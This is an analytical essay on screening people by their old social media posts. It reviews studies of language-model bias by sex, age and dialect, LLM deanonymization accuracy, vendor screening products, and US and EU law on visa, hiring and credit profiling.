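Some exaggeration comes from weak accuracy. A model that predicts a trait poorly gives nearly everyone a score close to the average, so an ordinary gap between the sexes looks large next to the small differences between individuals. If a model reproduces the gap exactly and its predictions correlate r with the ratings, the gap grows by a factor of about 1/r relative to the spread of its predictions. For conscientiousness, where r was 0.33, that would give a gap of about 1.0, more than the model showed. For extraversion it would give only 0.19, so something else must have widened that gap, perhaps cues such as pitch of voice. In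 both cases, an employer who picks the highest predictions will pick far more of one sex than the trait would justify.

### Differences by sex and age

Peters and Matz found a larger gap when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated Facebook users. Women rated themselves about 0.15 standard deviations more agreeable than men did (calculated from the published test statistics), but in GPT-4's ratings the gap was about 0.9 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed and an employer wants people above the median, about 63% of the women and 28% of the men would qualify on GPT-4's ratings, compared with 52% and 46% on their own answers.

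Men and women with identical questionnaire scores would still differ by more than 0.8 standard deviations, on average, in GPT-4's ratings. If the questionnaire is accurate, this is strong evidence of measurement bias. But men may compare themselves with other men when they answer, which would hide a real difference between men and women. Ratings by people who know the users offline could help settle this.

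Peters and Matz also report that the models were less accurate for men, meaning that their ratings were further from men's self-reports. This difference appears to result from errors the models made for everyone, as the table shows for GPT-4.

| Trait | GPT-4's ratings overall | Sex rated higher by GPT-4 | Sex with larger errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Too low | Women | Men |
| Agreeableness | Too low | Women | Men |
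| Neuroticism | Too high | Neither, though women reported more | Men |
| Extraversion | Too high | Women | Women |

If a model underestimates everybody's agreeableness, its ratings will be more accurate for the group it rates as more agreeable, and if it overestimates everybody's extraversion, they will be less accurate for the group it rates as more extraverted. The pattern can therefore arise without women revealing more of themselves online, which is one of the explanations Peters and Matz suggest.

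The correlations between ratings and self-reports did not differ significantly between women and men, so the models may rank men as well as they rank women. But with about 630 women and 370 men, if the correlation were 0.30 in one group, it would have to be as low as about 0.18 in the other for the difference to be significant.

Differences by age were less consistent. GPT-3.5 made larger errors for older users on openness and conscientiousness and smaller ones on agreeableness, while GPT-4's errors did not differ by age. Both models rated older users as more agreeable, although older users did not describe themselves that way. "Older" here means the upper half of a group whose average age was 24, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would rate a 60-year-old.

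Language models rating job interviews exaggerated sex differences less. In the earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 685 simulated interviews, women rated themselves 0.10 standard deviations more extraverted than men did. Human observers and GPT-4 both rated women 0.31 higher, and GPT-3.5 rated them 0.37 higher. On conscientiousness, GPT-4's gap (0.40) was close to the self-reported one (0.42), but a model trained on the interviews produced a gap of 0.68. Koutsoumpis, Ghassemi and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Beyond traditional interviews* that their trained algorithm often amplified sex differences in favour of women.

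According to Booth and colleagues, the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using demographic information to adjust scores, so an employer can't fix such gaps by comparing men only with men.

### Judging people by their dialect

The comparisons so far involve people who wrote different things. Researchers can isolate the effect of how someone writes by giving a model two texts that have the same meaning but are written differently.

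In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into Standard American English. In one pair, "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race. Because real applicants write about different things, the researchers also ran the tests on unmatched tweets, and got similar results.

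The models associated people who wrote in African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of those who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used Standard American English. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explicitly about African Americans, the strongest associations were all positive. Training on human feedback had removed the models' open stereotypes but not the ones that dialect triggered.

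Newer models show the same pattern. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 15 self-introductions and 20 messages, each written in both dialects.

All 19 models were less likely to call the African American English version professional in tone, by 77 percentage points on average. This may partly reflect informality, because the dialect versions included casual spellings such as a dropped final "g", and Törnberg did not compare them with equally casual Standard American English. On questions about the writer, which are more relevant to trait inference, the models were 31 points less likely to call the writer hireable and 15 points less likely to say self-disciplined, a quality close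 to conscientiousness. Every model was less likely to call the dialect writer hireable, and the difference was statistically significant for 14.

Törnberg also put names associated with different ethnic groups into otherwise identical biographies. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by 3 points on average, but also as 6 points less likely to be self-disciplined. He suggests that developers have trained models to avoid the kind of discrimination that is easiest to test for. An employer who swapped names on job applications and looked only at hireability would conclude that these models slightly favour Black applicants, and would miss the much larger penalty for dialect.

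Models can also show more dialect bias when they compare two people's writing than when they rate each person's separately. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, with each pair saying the same thing in two dialects. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they rated the Standard American English versions as more articulate by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations (of the differences within pairs), but the gap in determination was under 0.2. When they saw both versions together, most gaps grew, and DeepSeek-V3's grew by about half on average. A recruiter who pastes in two applicants' posts and asks who is better may therefore get a more biased answer than one who asks about each separately. However, real applicants' posts would also differ in content, which might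 make the dialect less noticeable.

Kondapally and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a small open model, to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. The fine-tuning narrowed some gaps, widened others, and worked less well when the model compared tweets side by side. Telling the models to be fair often helped, but the results varied between runs and wordings.

These experiments show that dialect alone can change a rating, but not how much it would change a profile based on 1,000 comments, because each rating was based on one short text. More text might weaken the effect by adding evidence about the writer's conduct. But it might also strengthen the effect, since Hofmann and colleagues found that texts with more features of African American English triggered stronger stereotypes.

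Old posts are especially likely to expose people to this bias. Someone who writes a cover letter in Standard American English may have spent years talking to friends online in another dialect, which an employer who reads only the letter never sees. Hofmann and colleagues point out that applicant screening systems may already use text from social media.

A model's answers can also change with the identity it infers from someone's writing, even when it doesn't produce a trait score. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that models recommended lower salaries for non-White job applicants and higher ones for women than for men, based on identity markers in what the user wrote.

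### Other languages and cultures

There is much less evidence on groups outside the United States. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) extended the dialect test to Nigeria. They gave ten open models 260 sentences in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They measured how likely each model was to continue with particular adjectives when the prompt described a landlord screening tenants.

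Compared with Standard American English, Nigerian Pidgin made the models about 68% more likely to infer "corrupt" and 67% more likely to infer "lazy". African American English made them 33% more likely to infer "unstable" and less likely to infer "trustworthy". Nigerian Standard English, the formal variety taught in schools, did slightly better than Standard American English. So the models did not penalise every sign that a writer was Nigerian, and the prestige of the variety seems to matter.

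The effects were small overall, only modestly larger than those from replacing the sentence with a trivial fact such as liking red or blue. Pidgin made "unreliable" more likely, but it raised the likelihood of "reliable" by more. This looks more like a model processing unfamiliar text poorly than a consistent stereotype. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them.

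Nigerian Standard English is the closest these studies come to second-language writing, but it is a poor substitute because many Nigerians use it fluently. The concern about learners is that a model will mistake their grammatical errors for carelessness. The trait studies described so far don't compare learners with native speakers, so the shortlist example at the start of this section is only a plausible case.

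They also do not test autistic writers separately. An autistic person who writes bluntly and literally might get a low agreeableness score despite being considerate towards the people around them. Machine translation raises similar problems, because it can strip out irony or the polite forms that some languages build into verbs. Researchers could test this by having a model score bilingual people's posts in both languages and comparing both sets of scores with the same questionnaire.

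Trait studies from Italy, Russia and China each used a different method, so differences between their results can't be attributed to language or culture.

### Who has an old record

Some people have far more old posts than others, which adds an inequality regardless of how a model reads them. Suppose an employer searches applicants' histories for anything offensive, and that one comment in 1,000 looks offensive out of context, whoever wrote it. Dana has been posting since she was 14 and has 3,000 comments. A 60-year-old applicant joined his first forum at 50 and has 200. The chance of finding at least one such comment among n comments is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 95% for Dana and 18% for him, even though they behave equally well.

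An average over all of someone's comments wouldn't have this problem, but the age of the writing would still matter. By the decay estimate given earlier, the same procedure is much less accurate for a 20-year-old whose comments date from childhood than for someone who wrote only in middle age. It is also likely to make the younger person look worse, because they have matured since writing the comments.

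Both parts of this argument have some support. Studies that follow people over time have measured how much traits change, and the effect of longer records follows from simple arithmetic. But the size of the resulting disadvantage is an estimate. To measure it, researchers would need to compare younger and older applicants whose posts a model had scored and whose later conduct was known.

Readers can make allowances for a writer's youth only if they know the writer's age. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six leading models, used texts whose style did not fit the stereotype of the writer's age. The models misjudged the writers' ages, and their confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. A teenager who wrote formally could therefore be judged as an adult. The study also cites work by Wyss and Overdorf on programs that guess who wrote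 a social media post. When the real author was not among the candidates, the program tended to choose someone from the same demographic group. If an employer tries to match an anonymous old account to an applicant, the applicant could be blamed for a stranger's posts partly because the two have similar backgrounds.

The argument about cleaning up old posts has less evidence. Deleting ten years of comments takes time and access to old accounts, and some people can pay a firm to do it, so those with money and good advice probably end up with cleaner records. To test this, researchers could save people's posts, then check some years later whose had disappeared and how those people behaved.

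Changing norms and dangers are even harder to measure. A gay teenager in 2006 might have joined in with homophobic jokes to protect himself from suspicion, and a model could misclassify these jokes as hostility. Someone else may have written openly about politics in a country that later began to punish such posts, and then deleted everything or stopped posting. Comparing posts only with others from the same year would not help either person, because their situations differed from most other writers' at the time.

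### Human readers are biased too

The realistic alternative to a biased model is often a biased recruiter. Hofmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi as more criminal and less trustworthy when he used African American English than when he used the standard variety. *Sounding Black* cites research in which people whom listeners could identify as Black from their speech earned 12% less than White workers, after allowing for skill, schooling and family background. The recruiters who rated students' Facebook profiles also tended to favour women and White applicants.

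A model can avoid some of these biases because it can rate applicants without seeing them. In the 685 simulated interviews, observers' extraversion ratings correlated 0.25 with how attractive the speaker looked. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were given only transcripts, the correlations were 0.10 and 0.12, close to the 0.12 for the speakers' ratings of themselves. Social media profiles usually include photographs, so giving a model only the text is a real advantage.

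Models are also far easier to test than recruiters. Törnberg collected more than four million answers, changing only a name or a dialect each time. A recruiter would soon notice the repeated biography, and might answer more carefully once she realised why it was repeated. Regulators could repeat such a test on every new version of a model.

Even if anyone can audit a model, someone still has to do it and test for the right things. The names experiment shows that a narrow test can be misleading. Switching models may not help either, since the dialect penalty appeared in models from nine organisations.

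When many employers use the same model, its mistakes also fall on the same people. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of trustworthy applicants. If their mistakes were independent, about one trustworthy applicant in ten million would be rejected by all ten. If they all used the same model and the same posts, one in five would. Human mistakes aren't independent, because recruiters share prejudices, but the trained recruiters described earlier hardly agreed with one another about the same profiles. GPT-4o and Gemini agreed closely even where neither matched people's self-reports.

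It is unclear whether models or recruiters are less biased when judging people by their old posts, because the dialect studies compared texts but did not ask recruiters to judge them. Hofmann and colleagues compared the models' associations with stereotypes that Americans had reported in surveys since 1933, and found that the models' associations were more negative than any of the reported stereotypes. But people may report milder views in a survey than they act on when hiring.

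### What a fair comparison would need

In a proper test, models and recruiters would judge the same people from the same posts, without photographs, and researchers would then follow those people for several years. The sample would include second-language writers, speakers of different dialects and people of many ages. The test would also need a measure of each trait that works equally well in every group. If a questionnaire item means something different to older people, or supervisors rate one group unfairly low, a model that reproduces the error will look accurate.

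For each group, researchers should report the average score, how people with the same trait level score, and what outcomes people with the same score have, as well as the correlation. Correlations within each group would not show the gap in GPT-4's agreeableness ratings.

Matched texts would still help find the cause of a difference, but they should be as long as the histories that employers read. A researcher could take 500 real comments by one person, rewrite them in another dialect or correct their grammar, and measure how much the profile changes.

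Researchers studying old posts would need to record how old each person was when writing, how much text survives and what the person has deleted. They should also include people with no old posts, since an employer might treat an empty record as clean or as suspicious.

A study needs about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a score correlates 0.30 with a trait in one group and 0.20 in another. That is more than the whole sample in Peters and Matz's study. Comparing young and old speakers of two dialects would take four groups of that size.

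## How old posts are used in hiring, border and credit decisions

The errors measured so far occur when a person or a model interprets someone's posts. Real screening also involves collecting the posts and acting on the result, and mistakes at either stage can make even a perfect interpretation useless.

Suppose Dana applies for a job with an American company in 2026, and the company pays a vendor to screen her social media. The table lists the steps her application goes through.

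| Step | Error that can enter | Whether Dana could spot it in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Finding accounts | The search misses some, and the rest pass for her whole record | Yes, if the report lists the accounts |
| Linking them to her | A stranger's account goes into her file | Yes, easily |
| Selecting posts | The worst or least typical posts stand for all of them | Yes, if it includes the posts |
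| Summarising or scoring | A joke counts as a threat, or a score describes a trait she doesn't have | A misread joke, yes; a wrong trait score, hardly |
| Deciding | The employer gives the result more weight than it deserves | No |

### Matching accounts to people

A search can start with little information about the candidate. The sample request in Ferretly's *AI-Powered Social Media Screening*, a product page from a vendor that sells to employers, contains only a name, a city and a state, though clients may well supply more. Many profiles will fit a common name. Fisher Phillips' *Employers Turn to AI to Screen Candidates’ Social Media*, a law firm's guidance for employers, lists wrong-person matches, impersonation and stale content as risks.

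Ferretly's product page describes human review as optional, with analysts who match profiles to the applicant and remove false positives. Elsewhere, the company tells customers that human reviewers verify findings before it delivers a report. An employer would therefore need to ask whether a person checked a particular report.

Connecting a pseudonymous account to a name used to take hours of work. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how often language models can now do it. They took 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their real identities, removed the identifying details, and had a model work out who each person was. It named the right person in 226 cases and the wrong person in 25, and gave no answer in 86, so one in ten of the names it gave was wrong. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, between 10% and 28% of the names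 were wrong.

An employer works in the other direction, starting with a name and looking for the account. Lermen and colleagues also tested this, with 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The models found the right account for 54% of people at a setting where 10% of the matches were wrong, and for 45% at a stricter setting where 1% were wrong. For every 1,000 people, the lenient setting would match about 60 to a stranger's account, and the strict one about 5. A vendor could therefore avoid most false matches while losing fairly few correct ones.

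An employer would probably get worse results than these. The people in the tests had publicly linked their accounts to their names, and the researchers acknowledge that such users are easier to identify than most. Everyone in the LinkedIn test also had a forum account. Suppose that only 200 of 1,000 applicants have used the forum. At the lenient setting, the models would find the right account for 108 of them and a wrong one for 12. If the models also wrongly matched 5% of the other 800 applicants (an assumed rate), they would add 40 false matches, and about a third of the accounts they reported would belong to the wrong person.

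A stricter threshold helps here as well. In a test on Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had an account to find, nine in ten of the models' answers could still be right, but the models would then find only about 9% of those accounts. The researchers made each pair by splitting a single user's history in two, and these halves are more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate.

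Matching some applicants to the wrong online profiles lowers a vendor's average accuracy just slightly. If a text score correlates 0.30 with a trait and 10% of the profiles belong to random strangers, the correlation falls only to 0.27. Researchers could easily miss that drop in a validation study, even though one applicant in ten would get a score that describes someone else.

### Choosing the posts

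Background Runner's *Social Media Screening* offers to review up to seven years of an applicant's history in 14 categories, covering original posts, likes, replies, reposts and the text in memes. Likes and reposts can be weaker evidence of an applicant's views than original posts, because somebody may repost a slur to condemn it, and a like takes less thought than a comment.

Ferretly's product page shows a dashboard for a sample applicant with 45 flags, including one for a threat, one for self-harm, four for politics or government, six for profanity and seven for pictures of weapons. An employer has an obvious interest in the threat, but the self-harm flag might reveal an illness, and the political flags might reveal views unrelated to the job. Fisher Phillips warn that an employer who learns about an applicant's disability, religion or pregnancy this way may struggle to show that the information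 played no part in the decision.

Longer records contain more flags, so a report should also give the total number of posts. A manager who sees only the six of Dana's 3,000 comments that contain swear words may think she swears all the time.

### Flagging conduct and inferring character

Some screening companies report particular posts. Fama, for example, looks for eight types of misconduct. In *Our Product*, it promises to require candidates' consent, remove information about protected groups and report only high-risk behaviour. If Fama flags a threat, the employer can read the post, and the candidate can explain if she was quoting a film.

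Others infer what the applicant is like. Ferretly's *Understanding Work Style Through Digital Footprints* describes the Big Five scores that the company offers employers. A trained model produces them from public posts. Ferretly says the feature was "inspired by" peer-reviewed research such as a 2013 study by Stoughton, Thompson and Meade, but that research can't establish how accurate Ferretly's scores are. Outside auditors found that scores from Humantic AI and Crystal, two other products that predict applicants' personality, were too unstable to count as valid tests.

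Flagging posts and scoring traits require different evidence. To validate flags, a vendor has to show that it finds most of the threats and slurs in a sample of posts and that few of its flags are mistaken. Current language models should be good at this because the task is mostly reading, though they may misjudge sarcasm or an unfamiliar dialect. To validate a trait score, the vendor also has to show that a person's words reflect a lasting tendency, and that link is weak. For most social media text, trait scores correlate with questionnaire results at around 0.3 at best.

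An employer who uses flags to guess how someone will behave at work is also making a prediction. There is little evidence on whether a person who posted a slur in 2017 is more likely to harass colleagues in 2026. But the employer may not need such evidence to reject an applicant. A school might refuse to hire someone who recently threatened a pupil online, regardless of the chance that he would do it again. It would have much less reason to reject someone for an old insult he posted as a teenager.

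A summary label can turn a record of what someone published into a forecast about that person. A sample report in Ferretly's *AI-Powered Social Media Screening* flags an applicant's posts and rates the applicant "Medium Risk". That rating needs the same support as any other forecast. The same page advertises that screening can reduce "toxic hire risk" by 85%. Establishing that figure would take a follow-up study like the one proposed earlier for interview scores, in which the employer hires without looking at the screening results.

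Ferretly warns that its personality scores "cannot be used as the basis for adverse hiring decisions". It recommends using them alongside interviews and references, and notes that a limited social media presence may make them less reliable. The ban on adverse decisions is hard to follow in practice, since an employer who uses the scores to choose between two candidates rejects one of them partly because of a score.

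The scores are also hard to reconcile with some of the company's other marketing. In *Get a clear picture of candidate character with social media screening*, Ferretly promises results going back up to ten years and tells employers that ordinary background checks reveal nothing about an applicant's character. According to the estimates given earlier, a ten-year-old text reveals even less about someone's character than a new one.

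### Visas and travel permits

The United States government asks far more people for their social media accounts than any employer does. Since 2019, its standard visa forms have asked applicants for the social media usernames they used in the previous five years. For many types of visa, officials also carry out an "online presence review".

From 1 October 2026, these reviews also cover foreign journalists and the Canadian and Mexican professionals who enter under a trade agreement, according to the State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026). They already covered students, exchange visitors, fiancés and several kinds of temporary worker. Applicants in the new categories have to set all their social media profiles to "public".

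The five-year limit applies to accounts, not posts. If Dana opened an account at 14 and used it last month, she would have to list it, and an official could read everything still on it.

Visitors from 42 countries can make short trips to the United States without a visa, but they need an online permit called an ESTA. In December 2025, U.S. Customs and Border Protection gave notice in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Revision; Arrival and Departure Record (Form I-94)* (2025) that applicants would have to provide "their social media from the last 5 years". On 3 December 2026, van der Velde checked the official records for *The ESTA social media requirement is still a proposal* (2026) and found that the plan had not taken effect. The social media question was still optional, and the second of the two required public notices had not appeared.

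The agency had already proposed a mandatory question in 2021 and 2022, but it came back as optional in 2023 after a review by the White House budget office. The latest plan may also be scaled back. Van der Velde recounts that in May 2026 a Customs and Border Protection official described a version in which how much a traveller must disclose would depend on their other answers.

Officials look for more than threats. The State Department says in its announcement that applicants must credibly show a "genuine intent to abide by the terms of admission", so officials must judge whether they will keep a commitment. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal advocacy group that opposes the ESTA plan, notes that consular officers are also told to look for "hostile attitudes", a phrase that the government has not defined. The announcement does not mention AI, so it is unclear how much of the reading is done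 by software.

The government's own past reviews offer little support for the practice. The Brennan Center quotes a 2016 Department of Homeland Security briefing on four trials with refugees. In three, the accounts "did not yield clear, articulable links to national security concerns", even for people whom other checks had identified as possible threats. The fourth trial found nothing derogatory about anyone. These trials come close to testing criterion validity, because officials knew which applicants had raised concerns and could check whether their posts would have revealed those concerns. The quoted passages don't give the number of such applicants, which may have been very small.

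A 2017 privacy review of ESTA screening found that the department relied on a few anecdotes and had no adequate way to measure whether social media helped. It recommended tracking measures such as how often the information turned out to be wrong. Four years later, the budget office rejected a broader plan to collect accounts because the department had not shown its "practical utility". Federal rules define that term as actual usefulness, taking into account the information's "accuracy, validity, adequacy, and reliability", which are close to the criteria psychologists use to judge tests.

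The Brennan Center chose these documents to argue against the plan, and some are now dated. Officials complained in 2016 that screening took a lot of manual work, but a language model can now read and translate years of posts in minutes. It may also find signs that officials missed, though a traveller who plans violence has good reason not to post about it publicly.

Scale makes small error rates matter. Customs and Border Protection expects about 14.5 million ESTA applications a year, so a program that wrongly flagged one harmless traveller in 1,000 would flag about 14,500 people annually, nearly all of the people it flagged if real threats are as rare as they appear to be. (The Brennan Center's letter puts deadly terrorists at one in 13.9 billion visa-waiver travellers between 2002 and 2024. That can't be right, because at the current rate there would have been only about 330 million travellers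 in that time.)

### Lenders and insurers

In the best-known attempt to price insurance from posts, the British insurer Admiral planned in November 2016 to offer discounts to new drivers who let it analyse their Facebook posts and Likes. It would have treated short, specific sentences and firm plans to meet friends as signs of conscientiousness, and frequent exclamation marks as a sign of overconfidence. Facebook blocked the plan just before launch because its rules barred companies from using its data to decide who was eligible for a product.

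Admiral's idea depended on two inferences, from writing style to conscientiousness and from conscientiousness to safe driving, so it had the same weakness as predicting job performance from an inferred trait.

In 2019 New York's insurance regulator told life insurers that they could use outside data such as social media only if they could show that it did not unfairly discriminate and had a sound actuarial basis. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision, and few lenders would want to cite a lack of self-discipline inferred from old posts. But lenders and insurers rarely publish everything that goes into their scores, so it is hard to know whether any of them use posts today.

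### American law on screening reports

The main US federal law on background checks, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA), applies to companies that compile reports on people for others to use in hiring, insurance or credit decisions. It covers reports on a person's "character" and "personal characteristics". In 2011, staff at the Federal Trade Commission treated Social Intelligence, an early seller of social media checks, as one of these companies.

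If the FCRA applies to Dana's report, the employer has to tell her about the check, get her written permission, and give her a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it. She can dispute errors, and the vendor has to investigate. The vendor must also follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy".

That duty fits the first steps of the process well, because anyone can establish whether an account is Dana's or whether she wrote a certain comment. It is much less clear what an accurate personality score would be, and Dana can't produce a document showing that her conscientiousness is 4 and not 2. Ferretly's description of its scores as "not FCRA-certified" doesn't settle whether the law covers them. No government body certifies such products, and coverage depends on what the report contains and how people use it.

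The FCRA also keeps most adverse information older than seven years out of these reports, apart from criminal convictions, so a vendor reporting in December 2026 would have to leave out an ugly comment from 2016. The limit doesn't apply to jobs that pay $75,000 or more, which include many engineering jobs, or to large loans and life insurance policies. Ferretly's ten-year search can therefore be lawful for higher-paid jobs, and for lower-paid ones if the company leaves out the older material that the limit covers.

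The seven-year limit is a legal compromise and doesn't match any known rate at which posts become less informative about their authors. An employer may learn almost nothing about Dana at 21 from something she wrote at 15, but it could still appear in a report. A post written eight years ago by a man who was then 50 would be excluded, even though his traits have probably changed less.

Candidates have the fewest safeguards when employers do the screening themselves with a chatbot, which is also the cheapest and least tested method. A manager who pastes Dana's comments into a chatbot isn't buying a report from a screening company, so Dana may never learn that it happened.

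Courts are still deciding how broadly the law applies. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* concerns a company that sells software for scoring job applicants. Mills (2026) explains in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that the case tests whether such scores count as consumer reports under the FCRA. If they do, applicants would gain the right to see and dispute them. The law firm Fisher Phillips cites the lawsuit as a sign that courts may interpret the law broadly, but the filing shows only the plaintiffs' view.

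In a second case, *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants allege that Workday's AI screening tools filtered people out in ways that amount to unlawful discrimination. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports a ruling that lets claims under California law go ahead but does not find that the tools were biased.

Discrimination law gives employers their strongest incentive to validate a test. If the test screens out one group more than another, they may have to prove that it is related to the job. Fisher Phillips advises employers to treat a social media score like any other employment test and to document that it predicts performance. That incentive may be weakening at the federal level. According to a June 2026 government memo described by Mills, enforcement based on such group differences conflicts with the main federal law on employment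 discrimination. State laws such as California's would still apply.

### European law on profiling

The European Union's AI Act has banned companies and governments from some forms of social scoring since February 2025. The ban covers systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or inferred personality, if the score leads to bad treatment that is either in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what the person did.

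An employer who rejected Dana because a model rated her untrustworthy from ten years of her motorcycle comments would come close to social scoring as the Act describes it, since the comments would harm her in a different context from the one she wrote them in. But the Act also sets detailed rules for AI in recruitment, which implies that evaluating candidates with AI is lawful in general. Regulators and courts will have to decide which assessments are legitimate and which count as social scoring.

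Another ban covers using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It doesn't cover systems that help a person assess objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. A police force could therefore act on conduct such as an explicit threat, but it couldn't label someone a likely offender just because his posts suggested an impulsive character.

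The EU's AI Act classes AI for recruitment, credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, and visa decisions as high-risk. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, use suitable data, document accuracy and allow human oversight. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so the date that applies to employers and vendors may have changed.

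The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires companies to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date for its purpose. A vendor could store Dana's 2016 comment word for word and still break this rule by presenting it as a description of her today. Any report should therefore give the date of each post.

People can also ask companies to erase their data in many circumstances, and the right is especially strong for data that an online service collected from them as children. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression, and it works only against companies that Dana knows about. Deleting a forum comment doesn't delete a copy that a screening vendor has already made.

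The GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. When such a decision is allowed, the person can usually demand human review and contest the result. A company can't easily avoid these rules by having an employee approve decisions without reviewing them. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor's personality score.

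### Practice against testing standards

*Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published by three American professional associations, sets out psychologists' rules for tests that affect people's lives. Under these rules, a test's developers and users need evidence for each way they intend to interpret and use the scores, and nobody can call a test valid in general.

A score based on Dana's old posts would need evidence that scores from posts of that age predict performance in that kind of job. A correlation with a questionnaire filled in at the time wouldn't be enough. In the tests described earlier, recruiters' ratings of Facebook profiles did not predict job performance. Wilcox, Damarin and McDonald wrote in *Is cybervetting valuable?* (2021) that research evaluating online screening was "still in its infancy", even though the practice was already widespread.

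The standards also call for norms, meaning scores from a comparison group that is still relevant, and for publishers to renew them often enough. Old posts are unusual in needing two sets of comparison data. The vendor would have to compare Dana's posts from 2016 with what people her age wrote on the same site that year, and then know how people with scores like hers turned out by 2026.

Screening makes norms outdated by changing how people post. The Brennan Center expects travellers to delete accounts or tone down their posts if the ESTA question becomes mandatory. An empty account would then no longer mean what it did before the rule.

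Test developers must report how large the errors in their scores are likely to be. For flags, a vendor could publish the share of real threats it misses and the share of its flags that reviewers overturn. It should be possible to break these rates down by dialect and language, which matters because models judge some dialects more harshly. For personality scores, the vendor could print a range next to each number. With a correlation of 0.3, that range would cover most of the scale, and few employers would pay for such an imprecise score.

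The case for screening employees is strongest for serious misconduct. Fama's *Social Media Screening for Employment* argues that traditional background checks miss harassment, hate speech and threats of violence. That is plausible, since most such behaviour never leads to a criminal record. Fama also points out that current employees are involved in nearly a quarter of violent incidents at work. That figure would support screening only if many of those employees had posted warning signs beforehand and few nonviolent employees had posted anything similar.

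Employers also have a good practical argument for using a separate reviewer to screen applicants' social media. Most employers already look at it, and a manager who does so alone will see photographs, religious posts and news of a pregnancy. A reviewer who passes on only serious, job-related misconduct can keep much of this from the person making the decision. This argument supports a narrow search for misconduct, in which the reviewer attaches the posts and someone checks that the account belongs to the applicant. It does not support personality scores, because the fact that managers already search informally does not make an unvalidated score more accurate.

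Governments can argue that a single missed attacker could kill many people, so they are justified in accepting more false alarms than an employer could defend. The State Department says that every visa decision is a national security decision and that a visa is a privilege. A low threshold for flagging people makes sense if a flag leads to an interview or a closer look at other records. But false alarms take up officials' time, and even a very cautious policy needs some evidence that the people it flags are more dangerous than the people it doesn't.

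Under the standards, test takers can also challenge a score. An employer could do something similar by showing a job applicant the posts and allowing a few days to reply. Fisher Phillips recommend this even where the law doesn't require it, because a post may be satire or a quotation. Travellers have fewer options. Someone refused an ESTA can apply for a visa, but American courts generally won't review a consular officer's decision to refuse one. If an officer refuses an applicant after confusing them with someone else, the applicant may never learn of the mistake.
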